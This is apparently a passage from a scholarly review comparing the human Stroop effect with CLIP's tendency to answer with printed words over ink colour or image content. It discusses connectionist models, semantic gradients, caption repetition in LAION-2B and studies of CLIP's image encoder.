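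Each unit after the input layer adds up the activations it receives, multiplied by the strengths, or weights, of the connections. It also adds a constant called its bias. The logistic function converts the total into an activation between 0 and 1:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−total input))

This function is steepest when the total is zero and nearly flat far from zero. The network averages each unit's total input over successive cycles, so activation builds up gradually. A separate mechanism accumulates evidence for each answer, based on how far its output unit leads the other. The network responds when the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold, and the number of cycles this takes represents response time.

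During training, the network received either a word or an ink colour, never both. Backpropagation, a standard learning rule, adjusted the network's weights to reduce its errors. Every word appeared in every round of training, while each colour had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, so the word pathway became stronger.

Two further units represent the task. The colour-naming unit connects to the intermediate units of the colour pathway, and the reading unit to those of the word pathway. Each intermediate unit has a bias of −4, which leaves it almost inactive at rest. Switching on a task unit adds 4 to the input of each intermediate unit in its pathway, bringing the total to zero, where the logistic function is steepest.

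In the paper, the trained weight from the word RED to its intermediate unit is 2.63, while the corresponding weight for red ink is 2.20. With the reading task off, the total for the word is −4 + 2.63 = −1.37, and the logistic function gives an activation of about 0.20. With the reading task on, the total is 2.63 and the activation is about 0.93.

| Input | Its task unit | Activation before the input | Activation after it | Increase |
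|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word RED | Off | 0.018 | 0.203 | 0.185 |
| Word RED | On | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0.433 |
| Red ink | Off | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| Red ink | On | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.400 |

The same word therefore raises the activation of its unit 2.3 times as much when the task unit is on. The table also explains some of the asymmetry. When the task is to name the ink, the ignored word raises activation 46 percent as much as the ink does. When the task is to read, the ignored ink raises it only 29 percent as much as the word does. The connections from the intermediate units to the responses are also stronger in the word pathway, which widens the gap. Most of the difference probably comes from these connections, because the weights in the table started at 2 and changed little during training.

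When the network's task is to name the ink colour, the ink still determines the answer, but a conflicting word delays it. A calculation shows why the network produces more interference than facilitation, as people usually do. Suppose the correct output unit has a total input of 1 and an activation of 0.73. A matching word that adds 1 to the input raises the activation to 0.88, a gain of 0.15. A conflicting word that subtracts 1 from the input lowers the activation to 0.50, a loss of 0.23.

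The network also reproduced the results of the two experiments fairly well. Showing the colour before the word had only a small effect on reading, because a weak pathway with its task unit off passes on little activation, however much time it has. For the shape experiment, Cohen and colleagues added a third pathway and trained it for the same number of trials per shape as the human subjects. Shapes and colours exchanged roles, as they had in people.

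Cohen and colleagues had to adjust their network to fit the human data. The first version named newly learned shapes much too slowly, so they added a temporary, indirect route for shapes. They also changed how strongly attention suppressed the irrelevant pathway from one experiment to another. Even then, the network did not reproduce the drop in interference that people show when the word appears well before the colour. Halfway through the shape training, shapes and colours interfered strongly with each other in people but only slightly in the network.

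Facilitation is a more basic problem for the network, which produces it by the same mechanism as interference. Anything that changes one should therefore usually change the other. But MacLeod and MacDonald cite evidence that practice strongly affects interference without affecting facilitation, and that the two are uncorrelated across individuals. They suspect that much apparent facilitation comes from people accidentally reading the congruent word.

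Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, explain the word's influence differently. Their network has one map of colours and another of colour names, and a written word feeds directly into the map of names. Giving the word more influence made responses faster when the word matched the colour but caused more errors when it did not. They chose the setting that best balanced speed against errors, and they treat interference as a trade-off for fast responses overall.

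At that setting, the network named the colour correctly in 100 percent of congruent cases, 87.5 percent of cases without a word and 83.0 percent of incongruent cases. But a matching word cut about 36 steps compared with no word, while a conflicting word added only about 19. Human experiments usually find more interference than facilitation, so the older network fits the human results better on this point.

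### Word and ink directions in CLIP

The two-pathway network suggests one reason why CLIP answers wrongly in cases where people are just slow to answer. With neither task unit on, the word RED would bring its intermediate unit to 0.20, and a conflicting ink colour would bring its intermediate unit to 0.14. The word's stronger output connections would then determine the response. CLIP's image encoder has no task unit. It produces the image vector before that vector is compared with any candidate text about ink or words, so the task cannot strengthen the colour signal inside the encoder.

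One can measure how far words and ink colours move CLIP's image vectors, even though CLIP doesn't have two separate pathways whose weights could be compared. To do this, Teker and colleagues averaged the vectors of images that shared a written word, and of those that shared an ink colour, keeping only the dimensions that varied little within each group. Subtracting the average for RED from the average for BLUE gives the direction from the word RED to the word BLUE, and the same method works for inks.

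The word directions were about 2.1 times as long as the ink directions and easier to tell apart. The averages for different inks pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.79, so replacing one ink's average with another's makes a less distinctive change.

Teker and colleagues then edited the vectors of individual images. To change the word from RED to BLUE, for example, they subtracted the RED average and added the BLUE one. They counted an edit as successful if the new vector was closer to the candidate text for the target than to the text for the original. All of the word edits succeeded, compared with 36.7 percent of the ink edits. On average, similarity to the target text was 0.093 higher than similarity to the original text after a word edit, and 0.002 lower after an ink edit.

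The ink edits must have failed because their direction was wrong, or at least mixed up with other information, rather than because they were too short. A longer edit naturally has more effect, but Teker and colleagues also scaled the edits by factors of up to two. At double size, an ink edit is nearly as long as an ordinary word edit, yet the ink edits still succeeded at about the chance rate.

The method may be partly responsible. The images in red ink contain different words, and changing the word moves the vector a great deal. A filter that keeps only stable dimensions may therefore discard some that carry colour along with those that carry words. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated how well one can edit ink colour. Combining the two edits increased the average lead from 0.093 to 0.117, so the ink edit may have contributed something, although its contribution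 is listed as only 0.007 in an appendix table.

The success rates also lack a baseline. CLIP's vector for the word GREEN in red ink is probably closer to the text for green ink than to the text for red ink before any edit. An ink edit from red to green would then count as a success even if it did nothing.

According to the main text, the averages included all images with a given word or ink, but the appendix mentions only congruent ones. The main text is more likely to be right, because using the same congruent images for both averages would have made the word and ink directions identical.

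A comparison by Teker and colleagues, which needed no editing, suggested the same conclusion. They measured the distances between vectors for plain colours, grey words and coloured words. Adding words to colours increased the distances more than adding colours to words did. This comparison is also imperfect, because the plain-colour images contained solid colour. Replacing a solid area with thin letters adds a word but also removes most of the colour.

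The measurements explain only part of the word's advantage. CLIP chooses an answer by comparing the directions of vectors, so a feature that moves the image vector further tends to win. CLIP can usually name the ink colour of a nonsense word, so it does encode colour, but a colour word evidently overwhelms that information. A stronger test would weaken the word directions and check whether CLIP then named the ink correctly. Experiments that disable text-reading parts of the encoder come closer to this. Neither kind of experiment can explain why training made words move the image vector further than colours do.

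### Units for words and colours

*Color in Visual-Language Models* examines individual units in the image encoder. Arias and colleagues collected the images that activated each unit most strongly and calculated what share of the total activation came from images with a particular colour label, such as red ink or the word RED. They sorted the units that responded to the Stroop images into four types, according to what each responds to: a visible colour, any written word, one colour word, or a colour in any form (word, ink or background).

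The shallow layers, which process the image first, contained many units for black, white and grey and a smaller group for other colours. The black, white and grey units help to represent edges and basic shapes. Units for particular colour words became more common in deeper layers, as the encoder combined strokes into letters and words. Multimodal units, which respond to a colour in all its forms, appeared in shallow layers. This surprised Arias and colleagues, because earlier studies had found such units only in deep layers.

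The number of word units increases towards the output, which is consistent with the word's influence on the answer. But this is weak evidence that the increase causes that influence, because a few units with strong connections could matter more than many with weak ones. Arias and colleagues counted the units but did not switch any off to test their effect on the answer.

They also suggest that learning to read may have turned colour units into units for patterns, because CLIP has somewhat fewer colour-selective units than ordinary object-recognition networks. They assume that CLIP's image encoder was trained on ImageNet before captions, but OpenAI's original paper reports training CLIP from scratch, so it had no earlier colour units for reading to displace. Training on captions might still have left fewer units for colour from the start. Training the same network with and without text in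 the images could test this.

### Captions that repeat the text in the image

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the training data. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images in LAION-2B, a large public collection of web images with captions. About 55 percent of the images contained text, and in 61 percent of those, the caption repeated at least one of the words. Over the whole collection, 15 percent of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30 percent when near matches were included to allow for recognition errors.

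When words in an image also appear in its caption, a contrastive model can use them as a shortcut to match the two. If a book cover shows the title and the caption repeats it, the model may be able to match them by reading a few letters, without recognising anything else in the picture.

Lin and colleagues measured how much OpenAI's CLIP relies on the repeated words by painting them out. This reduced the average similarity between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.299, while painting out random areas of comparable shape left it at 0.334. The difference of about 0.035 is nearly as large as the 0.04 shift that reversed CLIP's answer in the earlier example with RED in blue ink.

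CLIP's own bias towards printed words may have increased the repetition in LAION-2B. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter the data, discarding pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and a model that favours printed words will keep more captions that repeat them. In CC12M, a smaller collection that was not filtered with CLIP, only 6 percent of caption words appeared in the image, or 17 percent with near matches, so repetition is common on the web even without CLIP filtering. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different, private collection, and nobody outside the company can count the repeated words there.

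Lin and colleagues tested whether the captions cause the preference by training new CLIP models on subsets of three million image-caption pairs, using the same settings each time. They measured reading by how closely each model matched an image of a word on a blank background to the same word as text. Models trained only on images containing text matched the two more closely than models trained on a random selection, and models trained on images without text matched them less closely.

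The captions mattered as well as the images. A model trained only on images containing text, with captions that repeated none of it, classified 19.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the 20.4 percent for a random subset. When every word of every caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent. That model had evidently learned very little about objects, as one would expect if it could match images to captions by reading alone. Images whose captions consist entirely of words printed in them may also show fewer ordinary objects, so this shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

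Raising the share of caption words that appeared in the image did not strengthen the match between printed words and text, perhaps because the captions in those subsets were shorter. Lin and colleagues got stronger text matching by selecting the image-caption pairs whose CLIP similarity fell most when they removed the text from the image. How much the printed words help to find the right caption may therefore matter more than the proportion of repeated words.

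They also trained a larger model on about 107 million pairs after removing every image in which the software detected text. Its average similarity for printed words was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.268 for a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs. Raw similarities can differ between models for reasons unrelated to reading, but the difference is large and in the expected direction. The model trained on filtered data still classified 52.6 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a useful contrastive model does not need such a strong response to text.

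### How far do captions resemble practice?

Cohen and colleagues attribute the strength of the word pathway mainly to the amount of practice, but also to its consistency. A string of letters nearly always goes with the same word, while red may go with heat, embarrassment or "stop". Captions probably have a similar bias. A printed title often appears unchanged in the caption, but caption writers have little reason to mention the colour of the letters. The parallel with human practice is therefore plausible for both amount and consistency.

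Lin and colleagues counted how often captions repeat printed words, but not how often they name a visible colour. Without the second count, we cannot say whether CLIP, like Cohen's network, gets ten times as much training on words as on colours. The team also did not give its retrained models a Stroop test. The experiments provide causal evidence that training data affect how strongly a model responds to text, but do not yet show that training data determine whether text overrides ink colour.

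CLIP's training also differs from that of Cohen's network in a way that may matter more than the total amount of practice. Cohen's network learned words and colours on separate trials, so learning one could not make the other unnecessary. In web data, the text and the colour occur in the same image. Once CLIP can use the text to match an image to its caption, the error is small, and further training does little to teach it the colour.

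Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, added a visual tag that identified the task to every training image for a robot-control model. The model never learned to use the tag, because the language instructions already fitted the data. This shows that frequency alone does not guarantee that a model will learn a cue. Xie and Alanwar also tested six vision-language models, which gave more weight to more reliable cues but adjusted the weights only 11 to 82 percent as steeply as an ideal observer would. Neither experiment used coloured words, but together they suggest that CLIP may favour text because text is a reliable guide to the caption and makes other cues redundant.

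A version of the shape experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could add unfamiliar shapes to the training images, give each shape a colour name in the captions, and vary how many of these pairs the model is trained on. They could then test the model on a shape called "blue" in green ink. If the amount of practice explains the effect, the shape should influence the model's answers more as the number of pairs grows and eventually override the ink, as it did in people after twenty days. If redundancy explains it, the shape should gain little influence when something else in each training image already identifies the caption, however many pairs are used.

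## Does the meaning of the word matter, or only its presence?

Practice and web captions may explain why printed words have so much influence, but not how much of that influence depends on their meaning. A word might interfere because it names a possible wrong answer, because it is related to the right answer, or merely because it is a word. In people, all three contribute. In CLIP, a printed word changes the answer most reliably when the same word is among the candidate texts, and the word's relation to the pictured object seems to make no difference.

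### Klein's gradient

Hardly anyone followed up Stroop's work for about thirty years. MacLeod credits George Klein with reviving the subject in 1964. Klein had people name four ink colours (red, blue, green and yellow) and gave each group a different kind of item. Levin and Tzelgov (2016), in *What Klein’s “Semantic Gradient” Does and Does Not Really Show*, list the six kinds, here in order of increasing interference:

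- nonsense strings, such as HJH
- rare words, such as HELOT
- common words, such as HEART
- words associated with one of the inks, such as LEMON and SKY
- names of colours that were not among the inks, such as PURPLE
- names of the four inks

The steps vary widely in size. According to MacLeod, interference fell by half when Klein replaced the names of the inks with other colour names, and declined more slowly after that. Even the nonsense strings caused a reliable delay. *The loci of Stroop effects* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2021) adds that only two of the five steps between neighbouring kinds were statistically significant, from rare to common words and from other colour names to the names of the inks. Colour-related words such as LEMON and SKY did not interfere reliably more than common words such as HEART, even though Klein's study is famous for showing that meaning matters.

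Levin and Tzelgov repeated the experiment in Hebrew and Russian, with geometric shapes as the baseline. The table gives average naming times in milliseconds across common and rare words.

| Item | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shape | 626 | 672 |
| One letter repeated | 670 | 717 |
| Unrelated word | 677 | 723 |
| Colour associate | 682 | 731 |
| Conflicting colour name | 759 | 818 |

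In both languages, a repeated letter produced about a third of the full delay. Most of the rest appeared only with colour names. Unrelated words and colour associates together added just 12 to 14 milliseconds to the delay from repeated letters.

The difference between colour associates and unrelated words was not significant in either language, and Levin and Tzelgov call this part of the gradient small and unstable. It is probably real, though, because in all seven groups they tested over four experiments, people were slower on average with the associates, by 5 to 31 milliseconds. The largest difference was in a group that had first looked at coloured pictures of the things named, such as a red tomato.

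The choice of words may explain some of the instability. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* (2026) compiled a list of colour associates and compared the same words in matching and mismatching ink. The effect was 0.55 standard deviations for words on the final list and 0.19 for other words.

Risko, Schmidt and Besner (2006), in *Filling a gap in the semantic gradient*, tested whether a word associated with a colour, such as LAKE with blue, interferes only when that colour is one of the ink colours people have to name. People took 651 milliseconds to name the ink when the associated colour was one of the ink colours, 643 when it was not, and 632 for unrelated words. More than half of the 19-millisecond effect remained when the associated colour was not an ink colour. The pattern was the same when people pressed keys instead of speaking.

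### Task conflict and informational conflict

The gradient seems to combine two kinds of conflict, which MacLeod and MacDonald distinguished in their 2000 review. Task conflict arises because letters prompt people to read when they should be naming a colour. Informational conflict arises from the word's meaning, as when it names a colour that differs from the ink. An unrelated word causes only task conflict, while a conflicting colour name causes both. If both kinds of word cause equal task conflict, the Hebrew figures divide into 51 milliseconds of task conflict and 82 of informational conflict.

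Parris (2014), in *Task conflict in the Stroop task*, found evidence for the distinction by changing the pace of the test. The next word appeared either 3.5 seconds or 0.2 seconds after each response. At the faster pace, interference fell from 45 to 15 milliseconds, but facilitation rose from 8 to 46. A weaker influence from the word doesn't explain this result by itself, because it should have reduced both effects. People became faster on incongruent words (by 36 milliseconds) and congruent ones (by 44), while their times for neutral words barely changed.

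Parris concludes that the faster pace kept people focused on the colours and so reduced task conflict, which slows responses to congruent and incongruent words alike. The neutral words weaken this explanation because they also prompt reading, so responses to them should have become faster too. Parris suggests that colour names prompt reading more strongly because they are also answers in the experiment. People also made more errors at the faster pace, so they may have responded faster partly by being less careful.

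When a word is unrelated to colour, its meaning may not matter at all. Parris and colleagues describe an experiment by Kinoshita and others in which pronounceable nonsense such as HIX interfered as much as real words such as HAT. Both interfered more than unpronounceable strings such as HDK, which interfered more than a row of Xs. The experimenters concluded that people had begun to work out how the letters sound, which got in the way of saying the colour.

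### Pictures with words printed on them

Every colour name is related to every ink colour, so it is hard to tell whether a colour word interferes because it is related to the right answer or because it belongs to the category the task is about. Experimenters can separate the two using picture-word interference, in which people name a drawing that has a word printed over it.

*Picture-word interference is a Stroop effect* (Starreveld and La Heij, 2016) describes earlier experiments by La Heij with six pictures, three of fruit and three of body parts. A picture of a pear could appear with CHERRY or NOSE, which named other pictures in the set, or with LEMON or HAND, which belonged to the same two categories but were never answers. It could also appear with the irrelevant word DOOR or with a row of Xs. Comparing these conditions divides the total interference into four parts.

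| Property of the word | Comparison for a picture of a pear | Share of interference |
|---|---|---|
| It is a possible answer | CHERRY and NOSE against LEMON and HAND | 20% |
| It belongs to a category used in the task | HAND against DOOR | 29% |
| It is related to the picture | CHERRY and LEMON against NOSE and HAND | 14% |
| It is a word | DOOR against a row of Xs | 37% |

Related words slow naming more than unrelated ones, but this was the smallest of the four parts of the interference. The first part, the added delay when the word is itself a possible answer, shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. In another study by La Heij, such words added 17 milliseconds when there were two pictures, 9 when there were four, and no measurable delay when there were eight.

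Starreveld and La Heij also compared colours and pictures directly. One group named four colours and another named four mammals, with the same arrangement of grey words on top. To make the displays alike, the experimenters drew the colours as scrambled lines taken from the animal pictures. When word and target appeared at the same time, interference was 61 milliseconds for colours and 72 for pictures, a difference that was not significant. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result supports the view that the two tasks differ mainly in the choice of words and answers.

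The apple labelled "iPod" resembles the picture task because the apple and the label are separate objects and the correct answer names an object. A coloured word has no separate object to recognise, since the letters themselves carry the colour. As in the picture task, the label can also be related to the apple, like PEAR, or unrelated, like IPOD. In La Heij's scheme, IPOD on an apple corresponds to NOSE on a pear, because both are unrelated words that are possible answers.

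Psychologists disagree about where the competition takes place. On one account, it happens while people are choosing a word. The picture of a pear activates "pear" most strongly but also activates "cherry", because both are fruit. Printing CHERRY activates "cherry" further, so the choice takes longer. On the other account, the competition comes later, between responses. The printed word is ready to be spoken before the picture's name, and the speaker has to reject it first.

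In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) review this dispute before turning to CLIP. They note that the first account does not fit all the findings, because the most strongly activated words do not always cause the most interference. Starreveld and La Heij have defended the first account elsewhere, but they say their comparison of colours and pictures is compatible with either account.

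Research on colour words has not settled this question either. In one design, people press the same key for blue and for yellow, so BLUE in yellow ink creates a conflict of meanings but not of responses. Most studies compared such items with congruent ones and so could not isolate interference. Hasshim and Parris compared them with neutral words instead and found no difference. Parris and colleagues conclude that strong evidence supports separating task conflict from informational conflict, but that existing methods cannot divide informational conflict into a conflict of meanings and a conflict of responses.

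### Words printed over photographs

Lemesle and colleagues gave CLIP a version of the picture task. They took 274 photographs from two sets that neuroscientists use to study object recognition. They printed 150 words on each photograph, one at a time, to make 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". The words were red with a white outline, centred, and small enough to leave most of the object visible.

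CLIP then classified each image using candidate texts of the form "a photo of a dog", with either the 12 broad labels or the 138 specific ones. Lemesle and colleagues counted how often adding a printed word to a photograph changed CLIP's label for it, which they called the label-switching rate. This rate measures the word's influence rather than accuracy, since the original label could be wrong. The researchers also checked how often the new label fitted the word. With the broad labels, for example, "animal" would fit DOG.

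| Printed word | Candidate labels | Label changed | Changes in which the new label fitted the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Specific | Specific | 73.97% | 93.49% |
| Broad | Specific | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Specific | Broad | 28.29% | 36.30% |

CLIP usually chose the printed word when it was one of the candidate labels (first two rows). The label changed much less often when the word was not a candidate (last two rows). A specific word moved CLIP to the matching broad category in only about 10 percent of images, which is the product of the two percentages in the last row. The corresponding figure for the third row is about 19 percent.

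Meaning still had some effect in these rows. When CLIP changed its label, the new one fit the printed word more than one time in three, compared with about one in eleven if it had picked randomly from the other 11 broad labels. The word DOG can evidently move the image vector closer to the text "a photo of a animal", even though that text doesn't contain "dog".

### Does it matter what the picture shows?

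In people, a word interferes more when it is related to the picture. Lemesle and colleagues looked for this effect in CLIP by measuring how close in meaning the printed word was to CLIP's original label for the photograph. They used Word2Vec, a program that represents words as vectors based on the words that appear near them in ordinary text. In all four combinations, the printed word was no more closely related to the label in images where CLIP changed its answer than in the others. Similarity of spelling made no difference either. The results were the same for six versions of CLIP's image encoder, and changing the wording of the candidate texts did not produce an effect of relatedness.

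CLIP's initial confidence did seem to matter. The model was more likely to change its answer if it had given the original label a low probability, especially when the printed word was not among the candidates.

Lemesle and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder represents a written word separately from the thing it names. Most theories assume that, in people, the word "dog" and a picture of a dog activate the same meaning, and this overlap is supposed to make related words interfere more. Without this overlap, a model could still answer with the word instead of the picture's content, but whether the two were related would not matter.

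The lack of an effect is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the label-switching rate is a coarse measure. A related word might shift CLIP's scores more than an unrelated one without changing which label ranks first. Even in La Heij's experiments, which measured time in milliseconds, relatedness accounted for only 14 percent of the interference.

The first combination also could hardly have shown a difference between related and unrelated words, because nearly every word that could change CLIP's label did so. Each photograph appeared with each of the 12 broad words in turn, and one of those words was the label CLIP had already chosen. If the matching word never changed the label, at most 11 in 12 images, or 91.7 percent, could change. The reported rate is slightly higher, so CLIP must have changed its answer on a few images with a matching word too. The other three combinations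 are more informative because many labels stayed the same.

Another problem with the inference is that related words could change CLIP's answers more often even if written and pictured objects had nothing in common inside the image encoder. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 with the label "dog", 0.25 with "cat" and 0.18 with "truck", and printing a word on it adds 0.05 to the similarity with that word's label. Printing CAT raises "cat" to 0.30, above "dog", but printing TRUCK raises "truck" to only 0.23. The related word changes the answer because its label was already close behind. If printing a word added 0.12 instead, both words would change the answer, and relatedness would no longer matter. The result may therefore reflect the size of the word's effect on the scores as much as the way CLIP represents meaning.

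### Comparing the image vectors

Besides examining the answers, Lemesle and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the responses of a brain or a model to many pairs of stimuli. They calculated the dissimilarity (one minus cosine similarity) between CLIP's image vectors for each pair among 156 of the photographs, then arranged the results in a grid sorted by category. The vectors for faces were similar to each other, as were those for animals, so each category formed a block of low values. Two ordinary object-recognition networks, trained without captions, also produced these blocks.

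They then printed the same word on every photograph and recalculated the grid. All the images became more alike, but the blocks remained, and the grids for ANIMAL and PERSON looked much the same. If CLIP represented the word ANIMAL in the same way as a pictured animal, the word should have affected photographs of animals differently from the rest. In another comparison, photographs with ANIMAL printed on them were not especially close to plain photographs of animals.

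Simple vector addition would produce this pattern. Suppose that printing a word adds roughly the same vector w to every image vector. The difference between two images a and b stays the same, since

(a + w) − (b + w) = a − b

But the two images now share w, so the angle between them shrinks. If a, b and w all have length 1 and are at right angles, adding w raises the cosine between the images from 0 to 0.5. The images become more alike while the categories remain distinct. This is only a sketch of what CLIP might be doing, but it is consistent with Teker's experiments, in which word edits succeeded by adding and subtracting fixed vectors.

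In CLIP, a photograph of a dog and an image of the written word DOG can both match the text "dog" without resembling each other. Even a good match between an image and a text often has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. If two image vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same text vector, and their remaining parts are unrelated, the cosine between them is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Training on captions pulls both images towards the text but does not directly pull them towards each other.

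The grids do not rule out a small amount of shared meaning. Lemesle and colleagues judged the grids by eye, and a measure of the whole vector could miss an overlap in only a few dimensions. Their evidence that written and pictured animals differ in most respects is stronger than their evidence that the two have nothing in common.

### Nonsense words and the list of answers

Nonsense words keep text in the image while removing most of its meaning. Teker and colleagues replaced colour names with strings that resemble them, such as GRIV and BLIR, printed these in coloured ink, and gave CLIP the usual ten colours as candidates. The results on 500 images were as follows.

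| CLIP's answer | Share of images |
|---|---|
| The ink colour | 77.8% |
| The ink colour, which was also the colour that the string resembled | 9.8% |
| The colour that the string resembled, in a different ink | 5.6% |
| Some other colour | 6.8% |

The first two rows together suggest that CLIP named the ink correctly on 87.6 percent of the images, compared with the usual 78 percent. The misspelled colour names still had a slight influence. Of CLIP's 62 errors, 28 matched the colour that the string resembled. The other 34 were spread over eight colours, about four each, so CLIP was more than six times as likely to choose the colour the string resembled as any other wrong colour.

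Teker and colleagues then printed the invented word ZARP in each of the ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of colours CLIP could choose from. CLIP chose "zarp" every time instead of the ink colour.

The two results are compatible because adding a candidate text does not change how CLIP encodes the image, even though CLIP seems to ignore nonsense in one test and to follow it without exception in the other. Suppose that an image of ZARP in red ink has a similarity of 0.25 with the text for red, 0.24 with the text for blue and 0.29 with the text for "zarp". If only red and blue are available, CLIP assigns red a probability of 73 percent. If "zarp" is added, CLIP assigns it a probability of 98 percent. The printed string shifts the image vector in both tests, but it can determine the answer only if some candidate text lies in the direction of that shift.

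This explains much of the difference between the rows in the experiment with photographs. It also resembles the human finding that colour names interfere about twice as much when they are possible answers. The resemblance is limited, because people know the possible answers before they see the word, and this can affect how they process it. In CLIP, the list of possible answers affects only the final comparison. A closer test would be to print BROWN in red ink and leave "brown" off the list. People would still show about half the usual interference, but we can't tell from the experiments so far what CLIP would do.

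Teker and colleagues take the ZARP result as evidence that the word's advantage over the ink comes from matching text, not from the meaning of colours. The experiment shows that an exact match is enough, even for a meaningless string, but not that one is necessary. In the attacks by Goh and colleagues, the word "meow" made CLIP classify many photographs as Siamese cats, and dollar signs made it classify many as piggy banks. Neither label contains the printed characters, so CLIP must have learned to associate the characters with the label.

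The obvious test for a similar effect with colours is to use Klein's colour-associated words. If CLIP answered "blue" more often for SKY in red ink than for HEART in red ink, meaning would be affecting the choice of colour without any match in spelling. Teker and colleagues used only colour names and nonsense, so their experiments reproduce only the two ends of Klein's gradient.

Lemesle and colleagues placed a real word and nonsense strings over photographs. The word ANIMAL changed CLIP's label on 57.7 percent of the images. Two pronounceable strings derived from it, ATIPOL and ALIPIL, changed 26.6 and 28.5 percent, and a random string of ten consonants changed 18.2 percent. The order resembles the lower part of Klein's gradient, but CLIP does not speak, so pronunciation cannot be the reason. ATIPOL and ALIPIL look more like ANIMAL than the random string does, and they may shift the image's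 vector part of the way in the same direction.

The 18 percent for random letters also provides a rough baseline. Printing anything across the middle of a photograph changes some answers, perhaps by hiding part of the object or by making the photograph look like a poster. So some of the changes that Lemesle and colleagues found when the printed word was not a candidate may have had nothing to do with its meaning. The larger effect of ANIMAL does not prove that meaning was responsible either, because ANIMAL is also a far more familiar string, which will have appeared in many of the captions CLIP was trained on.

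### Spelling and meaning inside the encoder

Familiarity and meaning are easier to separate with pairs of real words. *Textural or Textual*, a paper by Wang and Ma presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, introduced a dataset called ToT built from two kinds of word pair. Synonyms share a meaning but look different, while look-alikes have similar spellings but different meanings. SOFA and COUCH would illustrate the first kind, and HOUSE and HORSE the second. A model that represents written words by their appearance should place look-alikes close together, while one that represents them by their meaning should place synonyms close together.

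Wang and Ma tracked how vision-language models represent these words from layer to layer. At each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the vectors vary. In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In later layers the intrinsic dimension fell and the models distinguished meanings better, but mostly because they distinguished spellings better. A model that can tell HOUSE from HORSE by their letters will also seem to tell a building from an animal. Words clearly separated by meaning only in the final block, the last group of layers.

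This does not contradict the comparison of image vectors by Lemesle and colleagues, even though they examined the encoder's output, after the final block. Written words could be grouped by meaning, with SOFA near COUCH, and still be far from photographs of sofas. That would also explain how the word DOG can pull an image towards the label "animal" without making it resemble a photograph of an animal.

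The multimodal neurons reported in 2021 are harder to reconcile with a complete separation, because some responded both to pictures of spiders and to the written word "spider". But Goh and colleagues examined individual units, while Lemesle and colleagues compared whole vectors. A few units could respond to both forms while many respond to only one, and the larger group would then dominate a comparison of whole vectors. To find out whether the shared units matter for interference, researchers could switch them off and check whether the word MEOW still makes the model label photographs as Siamese cats.

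## Is reading automatic in these models, and can it be switched off?

Psychologists often explain the Stroop effect by saying that reading is automatic, and the same explanation seems to suit a model that answers with the printed word. "Automatic" can mean that reading starts without intention, that it needs no attention, or that it cannot be stopped. Labuschagne and Besner (2015), in *Automaticity revisited*, point out that a process can count as automatic without meeting all of these criteria. The evidence that people read without intending to is much stronger than the evidence that they read without attention. CLIP's reading cannot depend on intention, for a reason unrelated to practice.

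### Reading without intending to

When the word RED slows people in naming the blue ink it is printed in, they have read a word they were trying to ignore, so reading can start unintentionally. How it proceeds might still depend on the task. *How Task Set and Task Switching Modulate Perceptual Processes* (Elchlepp, Monsell and Lavric, 2021) therefore distinguishes involuntary processes, which run without intention, from invariant ones, which run the same way whatever the task.

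In one experiment, people saw strings of red and blue letters. One task was to judge the string as a word, for example by deciding whether it was a real one. The other was to judge whether the two colours were arranged symmetrically, which kept their attention on the whole string. During both tasks, brain recordings showed different responses to words and nonwords, and to common and rare words, but the differences were much weaker and appeared later during the colour task. People had recognised the words without intending to, but recognition was stronger and faster when they meant to read.

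Interference also depends on how people respond. In the experiment by Kinoshita and others in which HIX interfered as much as HAT, people named the colours aloud. Elchlepp and colleagues had people press keys instead, and report that words, pronounceable nonsense and strings of consonants interfered equally, though more than a row of Xs. People apparently work out how the letters sound only when preparing to speak.

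### When the word is hard to read

If people could stop reading at will, they would presumably do so most readily when the irrelevant word was hard to read. Hershman, Keha and colleagues (2026) tested this with a counting task in *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict*. People saw a rectangle of coloured stripes and pressed a key to report how many colours it contained. In three experiments, the rectangle could also contain a digit, a Hebrew number word, or a number word with missing parts that people had to fill in mentally. A fourth experiment measured how long people took to identify these items.

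| Irrelevant item | Time to identify it | Effect of a matching item | Effect of a conflicting item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 560 ms | 11 ms faster | 41 ms slower |
| Number word | 602 ms | 3 ms slower | 38 ms slower |
| Incomplete number word | 637 ms | 19 ms slower | 37 ms slower |

Relative to plain stripes, interference from a conflicting item hardly changed as the item became harder to read, and a matching item, which should help, slowed people down when it was an incomplete word. Hershman and colleagues conclude that people carry out the irrelevant task even when it takes effort, and that their ability to suppress it is limited. The missing pieces may also have made the colours harder to count, since the plain stripes had no gaps. CLIP, by contrast, follows the word less often as the letters fade into the background.

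### Colouring a single letter

The claim that reading needs no attention rests partly on experiments in which people named a patch of colour more slowly when a word was printed beside it. But naming a colour takes little attention, so people may have had some to spare for the word. According to Elchlepp and colleagues, there is very little interference when the experimenter properly controls where people focus.

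Derek Besner and his co-workers directed people's attention to single letters within a word. In 1997 they found a smaller Stroop effect when only one letter was coloured than when the whole word was. In 1999 Besner and Jennifer Stolz marked the position of one letter just before the word appeared, which reduced the effect even when all the letters had the same colour. When they also gave the marked letter its own colour and asked people to name that colour, the effect could disappear.

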